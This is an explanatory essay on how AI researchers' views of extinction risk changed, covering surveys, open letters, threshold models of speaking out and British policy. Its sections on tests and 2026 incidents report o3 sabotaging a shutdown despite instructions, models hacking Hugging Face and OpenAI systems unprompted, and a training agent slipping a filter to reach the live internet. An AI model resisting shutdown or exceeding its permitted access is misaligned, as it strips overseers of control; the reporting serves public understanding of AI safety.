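Nicholas Carlini built his career on attacking machine-learning systems, for instance by making small changes to a picture of a cat so that a computer would label it guacamole, though a person would still see a cat. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, a text generator that it had hesitated to release in full. Carlini went as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable.

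In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says he was "right for the wrong reasons" in arguing that GPT-2 was harmless. The model harmed nobody because it was not capable enough to, and the people he argued against had been worried about what its successors might do.

By 2025 Carlini was worried too, mostly about what people would do with cheap machines that follow instructions. A criminal who wants to write a convincing fraudulent email has to spend hours or days researching the victim, so only rich targets are worth the effort, but a language model could research everybody. He makes similar arguments about surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of power. None of these dangers requires a machine with goals of its own. He places extinction further along the same spectrum, as a risk from much more capable systems.

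In October 2025 Carlini, who had moved to Anthropic that spring, gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling and published an extended version as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). He told the language-model researchers there that they had made the problem and it was their job to fix it. By his count, about 80% of the papers at the conference were on making models better, and 10% to 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously he counted. He was spending about half his own time on risks he would earlier have classed as science fiction.

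Carlini still mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and finds the best-known detailed scenario of an AI takeover quite unlikely. He asked his audience only for better reasons to reject such claims than that they sound like fiction. In the stages of uptake, he had reached action without full agreement. He also told readers that he stands to gain financially if language models succeed, which is a reason for caution about his view that building them may be worthwhile, but less of a reason to doubt his account of the harms.

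One of Carlini's examples was a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best models had answered 55% correctly when researchers presented the test at the previous year's conference, and 92% a year later. Carlini has doubts about the test, since questions that are hard for people may not be hard for a language model, but he had seen similar gains on one test after another.

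### A researcher who kept his view

Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, watched the same progress but did not come to expect catastrophe. He knows the opposing case well. In October 2025 he spent about three hours with Carlini and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the takeover scenario *AI 2027*.

In an earlier book, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that existential risk should not "detract" from the immediate harms of AI. Carlini reports that Kapoor now publicly regrets the word. Kapoor has thus become more willing to treat concern about extinction as legitimate, but he is far from sharing it. His main thesis is that organisations adopt new tools slowly, and a better model is hardly evidence against that.

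Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, could try the same chatbots, but they did not lead him to share their concern about advanced AI. Even if ChatGPT had convinced him that AGI was close, it would have given him little reason to doubt that designers would build in safeguards.

Hinton, Bengio and Carlini are prominent because they changed their minds, so we need the surveys, not their stories, to judge how common such changes were.

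### Shorter timelines, same risk

In the summer of 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In October 2023 the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. In the six years before 2022, it had moved by only one year.

These dates are rough. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when every occupation could be automated, respondents' forecast was 2116, later than their forecast for machines that can do every task, even though such machines should be able to do every job. But that forecast was still 48 years earlier than the one from 2022. Respondents thought AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

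Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. This looks odd only until one sees that the two questions concern different parts of a product:

chance of disaster from AI that arrives by a given date = chance that it arrives by then × chance of disaster if it arrives

The 5% is the estimated chance of disaster if advanced AI arrives, so it can stay the same even when researchers come to expect advanced AI sooner. Suppose a researcher gave advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years, then raised this to 60% after using GPT-4. If she still thinks it would have a 5% chance of ending in disaster, her estimate of the chance that it arrives in that period and ends in disaster triples from 1% to 3%, but her answer on the form is still 5%.

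The direct questions about extinction did not require respondents to assume that the machines would exist. But they had either no deadline or one a century away, so expecting the machines 13 years sooner would not change the answers much.

Shorter timelines could also have raised the second factor, since people would have less time to make the machines safe. Either few respondents reasoned this way or something else offset the effect. Chatbots that mostly follow instructions may have made advanced AI look more manageable. That would fit the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%, but nobody seems to have asked respondents for their reasons.

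Some timelines have since lengthened. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, said the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews held after that release with 20 people who study or promote AI safety. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but they were as committed as before. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the wait expected across the field had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20. She thought even a 30-year wait would justify having a lot of people work on the problem.

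Treating fast progress as alarming and slow progress as irrelevant is suspicious. Toner and the others mostly avoided this by changing their predicted dates. One of them was grateful that a delay gives people more time to prepare, though it doesn't make the eventual machine any safer. The disappointment was brief, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

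### Misbehaviour in tests

Systems that misbehave in tests are stronger evidence against LeCun's argument than systems that win prizes. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot would do roughly the same. This behaviour doesn't require a survival instinct, because training had presumably rewarded o3 for finishing problems.

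A sceptic can fairly reply that seven runs in a hundred on an artificial task don't demonstrate a danger. Uuk and colleagues made the same objection to the experiments they graded.

Tests can also miss problems. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture could work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. A clean test result is therefore not strong evidence that a system is safe, just as a bad result does not prove that it is dangerous.

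### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentions security incidents involving systems from two other companies, Anthropic and Meta. A model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly and left the model with internet access.

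OpenAI responded to the growing risks by suspending reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for success. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

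The improvements were not enough. On September 20 an agent was training on a search task with what should have been a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI admitted in a report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". The company stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

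The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the measures that followed, and frontier training now has no live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had also come to believe that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

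In this episode, an agent got past a barrier that its makers had relied on, two months after a worse failure and despite the repairs. That counts against the view that developers will fix such problems easily. Still, people noticed, stopped the training and kept it off for eleven days, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the agent resisted. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but poor evidence that people couldn't regain control, which the argument for extinction depends on.

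### Did the incidents change opinions?

Advances in AI systems changed what OpenAI did. A week into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company can adopt such a rule because it fears extinction, or because it fears lawsuits and another break-in, so the rule does not measure what its researchers believe.

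Some individuals became more alarmed in public. In September Paul Christiano, who had helped start the work on learning from human feedback, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But Christiano had worked on the problem for about a decade, so his statement doesn't show whether the incidents persuaded anyone who had been unconcerned. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, found scientists divided over the extinction warning that Chivers covered, which came from a researcher who had left Anthropic.

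*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is the most suggestive figure, but without the same researchers' answers from before July, we can't tell whether the incidents were responsible. Some may also want a slowdown because of unemployment or hacking and still think extinction very unlikely.

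No published data yet show that incidents or test results changed researchers' opinions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to find out whether they do, because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. The wave with the 2% and 10% estimates closed on June 10, 2026, a month before the trouble at Hugging Face began, so the institute could ask the same people the same question again and compare their answers. There is much better evidence that greater AI capability changed researchers' timelines.

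### Should they have seen it coming?

Critics of the researchers who changed their minds say that if GPT-4 was a good reason to worry in 2023, GPT-2 and GPT-3 should have been good reasons earlier, because the trend was already clear. Carlini makes this criticism of himself.

A researcher in 2019 might have thought there was an even chance that a program would converse fluently by 2023. If he would put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 60% should that happen and at 10% otherwise, his estimate in 2019 should already have been 35%, the average of the two. An estimate of 10% would have ignored the even chance that such a program would appear.

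A large change of mind is therefore reasonable only for someone the new system surprised. Bengio says it surprised him, but he also thought GPT-4 had improved mainly through more computing power and training, the kind of progress people could have extrapolated.

The surveys partly support the critics. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT, and had offered it to customers since January 2022. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer could have tried it, but they still gave almost the same date as respondents in 2016. Little over a year later, the date had moved 13 years earlier. GPT-4 was new information and may explain much of the change, but many researchers had probably not looked closely until everyone was talking about chatbots.

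Krueger recalls that established professors began coming to him with serious fears of extinction in 2021, and that more did so in 2022. He may have the dates slightly wrong, but if they are roughly right, some researchers changed their minds before ChatGPT was released.

In the researchers' defence, trends are easier to see in hindsight. Many promising AI methods had stalled before, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that confident extrapolation can fail. A researcher in 2019 who expected language models to stall too was relying on a pattern that had often held.

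That defence justifies researchers' beliefs better than their actions. Bengio recounts a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Machine-learning researchers had mostly learned Fermi's kind of caution, which suits deciding what to publish but is less suited than Szilard's to deciding what to prepare for.

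Carlini now tries to avoid repeating his mistake by writing down in advance what would change his mind. For example, he might support releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone make a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb. This works for dangers with warning signs, such as a model that helps with half the steps of making such a weapon, but it would not help with a system that behaved well in every test until people could no longer stop it.

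## Why worried researchers kept quiet, and what public statements changed

Piotr, the speech researcher who came to believe there was a 5% chance of catastrophe, told only his wife. If many other researchers also kept their worries private, the field was more worried than it sounded, and a few public statements could have made a large difference without changing anyone's opinion.

Advocates usually say that worried researchers kept quiet because speaking out would harm them and because they didn't know how many colleagues agreed with them. Many people have described the harm, but hardly anyone has measured it. The only good test of the second reason produced evidence against it.

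### What speaking could cost

People mention ridicule more than any other risk of speaking up. David Krueger says that even in the early 2020s, researchers who feared extinction would drop hints and watch how others reacted before saying more. A public example came in the spring of 2023, when a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger wrote that April that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't help laughing. Her laughter shows how the question sounded in politics, but it may have sounded different in a computer science department.

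Students had to worry about their supervisors too. Krueger remembers having about half a dozen conversations at every AI conference about professors who called alignment a waste of time. He had heard the same about deep learning some years earlier. That comparison suggests that a taboo about extinction was only part of the reason, since supervisors steer students away from most unproven subjects.

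The evidence about jobs and grants is weaker. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe a junior researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to reject it. They give this as a reason for surveying their field, not as a finding. By 2023 some funding encouraged concern about advanced AI. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, that academics are "always craving funding", and that large sums from effective altruist donors had probably influenced junior faculty. Both accounts could be right, because a donor may pay for safety research while a hiring committee is still put off by talk of extinction.

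Employers' interests can keep researchers from speaking publicly about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before speaking freely about the dangers. Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, and he told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he left partly because he couldn't continue his public outreach there. He also thought the institute's work was inadequate. The institute existed to study the risks of advanced AI, so even an employer that shares a concern can evidently limit what its staff say about it.

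A researcher might also keep quiet because he thinks somebody else is dealing with the problem. Andrew Ng came close to this in 2015, when he left long-term safety research to others. Nobody seems to have measured how common the attitude was. Once others have spoken, a frightened researcher finds it easier to speak, but one who is leaving the matter to them has even less reason to.

The evidence on all these consequences of speaking out is testimony, much of it from Krueger, who has spent years trying to get other researchers to do so. The accounts are plausible and mostly agree with one another, but we can't tell from them whether fear silenced one worried researcher in ten or nine in ten.

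### Ten researchers at lunch

The economist Timur Kuran studies preference falsification, his term for hiding one's opinions under social pressure. He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Citizens who despised their governments pretended to accept them, which made the governments look secure to everybody else. Opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them. They therefore have a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

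Pluralistic ignorance often accompanies preference falsification, but either can occur alone. An engineer may know that everyone on her team is worried and still say nothing because of her manager. On another team, people may misjudge one another's views only because the subject never comes up.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how a silence like this might break or persist. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on more than belief. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with tenure. Similarly, a postdoc terrified of advanced AI may wait for more colleagues to speak out than a mildly worried professor would.

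Imagine a department of ten researchers, each of whom will voice concern about AI only after a certain number of colleagues have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 says at lunch that AI might cause human extinction. That is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1 to speak. Two speakers are enough for the next, and eventually all ten have spoken.

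Now replace the researcher whose threshold is 1 with one whose threshold is 2. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. The first researcher speaks as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins in. The rule is the same in both departments:

number speaking in the next round = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number speaking now

The count in the first department rises one at a time from 0 to 10, while the count in the second stops at 1.

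A visitor would probably conclude that the first department was alarmed and the second was calm apart from one crank. Granovetter imagined newspapers making the same mistake about a crowd of a hundred potential rioters, and warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". By the same reasoning, neither the silence of machine-learning researchers in 2015 nor their public statements in 2023 are proof of how worried they were.

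The result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. If each of the nine silent researchers in the second department had a 1% chance each month of voicing a worry on impulse, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about two in three, and any one of them would be enough to set off the rest.

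A joint statement can deliberately produce the same effect as the blurted remark. An organiser could ask the two researchers with thresholds of 2 to speak on the same day as the first. Each of the three would then have two others alongside, and the remaining seven would follow. The number speaking would rise from one to ten without any change in how concerned each researcher was.

### Did researchers misjudge one another?

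A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance only if it asks people both what they think and what they believe others think. Michael and colleagues ran such a survey of language-processing researchers in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. They targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 5% of this group responded (327 of 6,323).

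Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of researchers in the target group would agree, choosing from five bands such as 20–40%. One statement was that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues report that 36% agreed and that the average guess was 37%.

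| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI's risks and benefits should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
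| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

The last two rows show that the method can detect when researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. They estimated their colleagues' views on catastrophe to within a percentage point.

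However, their guesses tended towards the middle of the scale, which would raise guesses about any view that only a third of people hold and could have hidden some underestimation. As a rough check, five other statements in the survey had between 36% and 42% agreement, and the average guesses for those ranged from 35% to 47%, so the guess of 37% for catastrophe was unremarkable. If respondents underestimated concern about catastrophe in particular, they did so only slightly.

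The average also combines everyone's guesses. To explain the silence, it matters more how many colleagues the worried third thought shared their concern, and they may have guessed lower than the rest. The survey also came late. Krueger says established professors had begun confiding their fears to him the year before, so any illusion in 2015 that few colleagues were worried might have faded by 2022.

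The sample may also not represent the field. Over a third of the respondents heard about the survey through Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. If worried people were more likely to answer, the true share in the field was below 36%, and respondents were overestimating it. Some people told Michael and colleagues that the phrase "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that machines don't make decisions, since people choose the data and the design. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%), which Michael and colleagues think may reflect the harm that technology has already done to these groups. Some of the 36% were probably not thinking about machines escaping control.

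Even so, these respondents knew that a large minority shared the worry, so believing they were almost alone doesn't explain why worried researchers among them kept quiet. A researcher who knows that a third of the field agrees with her may still expect people who disagree to sit on hiring committees. Or she may think a catastrophe is plausible, but not likely or urgent enough to bring up.

People on both sides of the later argument said the silent researchers agreed with them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said it was a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only a handful of people feared catastrophe, and that many would admit to concerns in private, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Chris Manning claimed a large, quiet majority for the other side. The survey partly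 supports both claims, since 64% of those who took a side rejected the statement about catastrophe, but 36% is far more than a handful. It also counts against Hendrycks's claim that the AI community was mistaken about the number, at least in the part of the community surveyed.

People do misjudge one another in individual cases. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official where the writer urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that the real worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The writer collects such stories to argue for bluntness, so we can't tell how many similar dinners turned out differently.

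### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The signatories included Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, but few people from the leading AI companies. No leading company announced a pause.

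Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, refused when Bengio asked him to sign. He told Brownell that he had read books by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark and found their scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said.

Some of those who did sign weren't worried about extinction either. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed because he feared job losses and disliked companies taking people's data without consent.

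The second statement appeared on May 30. It was a single 22-word sentence, which Meyer (2023) printed in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The signers wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told Mattila that he had initiated the statement. The Center for AI Safety published it and checked each signature by email or personal contact.

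Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered most and what to do about them, and that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. In Granovetter's simplest model every speaker has equal influence, but Hinton's signature probably had as much influence as dozens of others.

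Recruiters made use of this. Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, emailed Brena with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" and wrote that the aim was to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". A hesitant person could see from such an invitation who had already spoken. It did not work on Brena, whose hesitation came from disagreement rather than from being alone. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity was unscientific, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

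The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to help people who found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, by creating "common knowledge" that many experts shared that concern. This purpose closely fits the theory of pluralistic ignorance. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Anonymous surveys are bad at producing this. A researcher who reads that 36% of her field agrees with her doesn't know which 36%, or whether her head of department has read the same survey. If she sees a list of famous names on a newspaper's front page, she can assume that her head of department has seen it too.

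More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Sutton's co-author, Andrew Barto. No leaders from Meta had signed. Sutton assumed nobody had approached him the second time because his answer was obvious.

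### What a signature meant

Security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered a low bar, and realized only after seeing the headlines that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

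He also quoted Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They gave no count of the signers who held this view. They may well have been right about many signers, but someone can believe this and still consider the risk a priority.

Other critics disliked how little the sentence contained. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do it. In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, a professor of AI wrote that he was happy to work on reducing any risk, but that such wording was bound to cause alarm and whoever wrote it should explain how extinction could happen. These are fair complaints, and the omissions were deliberate.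 A more specific statement would have had fewer signatures, but each signature would have been easier to interpret.

Brownell's investigation raised the question of funding. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, though the Future of Life Institute's director said it had received none since 2020. Sutton called the statements a concerted effort to change the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without being dismissed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the May statement, used the same term for the organisers' goal. Everyone in a coordinated campaign can be sincere, and the threshold model suggests that some of them may be heard only if they coordinate. But because the organisers chose whom to ask, we can't infer from the list of names what share of the field agreed.

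In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another, much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

| Statement | What signers asked for | Prominent signers | Largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | Staff of the leading AI companies |
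| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Leaders of Meta |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Heads of the leading AI companies |

Company leaders signed the statement that asked nothing of their companies. They could do so without hypocrisy, since a person can believe that a risk is serious and also that a pause would only help a competitor. But their signatures are limited evidence of how concerned they were, because an executive gives up little by agreeing that something should be a priority and would give up a great deal by stopping a training run.

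The same goes for their employees. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who signed in May 2023 was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. Signing would have taken more courage at Meta, where Yann LeCun led AI research and ridiculed the idea.

### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left that company, and Digital Market Reports quoted him calling its culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave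 frontier AI companies*.

Resigning from a job is better evidence of conviction than signing a statement, because someone might sign after misreading a word of it. But a resignation usually has several causes, and Robinson's complaint was about how his employer behaved. Someone could share that complaint without expecting AI to cause extinction.

People who leave can speak without asking permission, and the company loses their skills and some of its credibility on safety. The case for staying is that somebody has to test and monitor these systems, and outsiders can't see the models before release. OpenAI depended on employees who were looking for problems when it noticed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, and when it halted training that September. If safety staff leave, their replacements may also be less worried.

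How easily a company can replace someone matters to both arguments. If it can hire an equally good safety researcher within a month, her leaving does it little harm and her staying does little good. If she is hard to replace, both choices matter more. She can probably learn more by asking whether managers have ever changed a decision because of her work. If they have postponed a release because of it, for example, she has a reason to stay that she would lack if she only wrote reports.

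Researchers can sometimes voice their concerns publicly and stay at an AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. But he is senior and his chief executive signed the 2023 statement, so a junior engineer at another company couldn't safely conclude much from his example.

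Granovetter's model suggests a further danger in leaving, which is that it may keep colleagues quiet. Suppose the ten researchers with thresholds from 0 to 9 all work for one company, and the one with a threshold of 0 resigns before speaking out. If the other nine count only current colleagues, none of them ever speaks. If they still count the one who left, the researcher with a threshold of 1 speaks next, and then the rest follow. The effect of a public resignation therefore depends partly on whether the people who remain regard it as a colleague's warning or an outsider's attack.

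### Did the statements change minds?

Hinton and Bengio had both changed their minds and said so before May 2023. The statement that month put their names together but did not change their views. It was more of a disclosure for some company leaders, and Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had expressed their concerns only in private.

There is little sign that the 2023 public statements made the average researcher more worried. Between AI Impacts' surveys before and after the statements, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same and the mean fell. The statements could have persuaded some researchers while helpful chatbots reassured others, but a large shift in opinion across the field would have shown up in the surveys.

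The public statements seem to have had more effect on what people could say than on what they believed. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety organisation, told Brownell that the letters had played a huge role in changing the conversation, and that he was gratified to know "we weren't crazy". He had been worried since 2015, and the letters showed him that others shared his concern. One person who signed the May statement later wrote that it had made extinction an acceptable topic, and that a slide with its text and selected names went into almost every talk to charities, business leaders and officials.

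Both of them wanted the statements to succeed, so they may exaggerate the effect. But Sutton, who deplored the campaign and said he was "extremely disappointed" in Hinton and Bengio for helping it, also thought it was changing what people considered reasonable. An effect is more likely to be real when both supporters and opponents describe it. Nobody laughed when a reporter again raised extinction at the White House after the May statement.

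In terms of the stages of uptake, the statements did more for legitimacy than for agreement.

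## How the concern reached governments

In a speech in October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read aloud the May statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

Researchers reached officials by testifying, signing statements and taking government jobs. Donors paid for policy fellowships and think tanks, companies lobbied, and voters eventually took an interest. Most of these efforts achieved less than the people behind them asked for.

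### Witnesses and signatories

On July 25, 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Russell wanted a regulator that could take unsafe systems off the market, and a compulsory off switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline of a law that would require companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models, but Congress never passed it.

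*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Russell had requested a kill switch three years earlier, but Guthrie was more likely responding to an earlier attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models than to testimony from 2023.

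Because the May 2023 statement proposed no measures, a politician could endorse it without promising anything. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September and proposed an international panel of scientists on AI.

The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The final law put extra duties on makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four risks that these companies must assess. The concern has probably influenced law more here than anywhere else. That influence came more from months of drafting by Bengio and others than from the statement, since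 the Parliament was already working on rules for such models when von der Leyen quoted it.

### Britain in 2023

In March 2023 the British government had no plan for a summit or a testing institute. Its policy paper that month left AI to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On April 24 it announced £100 million for a taskforce meant largely to help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The announcement came five weeks before the statement on extinction, so the statement can't have been the reason for the funding.

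The taskforce's purpose changed over the next two months. On May 24 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. On June 7, a week after the statement appeared, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. A few days later he said the three companies had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

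On June 18 the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April arguing for slowing the race to "God-like AI". He reported in September that when he arrived, the department had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced models. He recruited others from universities and companies.

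| Person | Background | Role in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chaired the taskforce |
| Henry de Zoete | Entrepreneur and former government adviser | Advised Sunak on AI |
| Matt Clifford | Technology investor | Represented Sunak in preparing the summit |
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine-learning researcher | Sat on the taskforce's advisory board |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Sat on the taskforce's advisory board |
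| Yarin Gal | Machine-learning researcher at Oxford | Directed research at the taskforce |
| David Krueger | Machine-learning researcher at Cambridge | Helped set up its research |

Several of these people already took extinction seriously, so Sunak was not hearing from a representative sample of the field. But the government followed only some of the advice it received. Hogarth had urged a slowdown in his essay, but the government did not attempt one. In the October speech, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. Geoffrey Hinton later told the BBC that he had advised people in Downing Street to consider a universal basic income, which the government never adopted.

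The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed problems of control among the causes, but did not mention extinction. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other signatories had called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

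The companies' promises were voluntary and hard to enforce. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access before a release. By the end of that year the institute had worked with its American counterpart to test new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, and had published the results.
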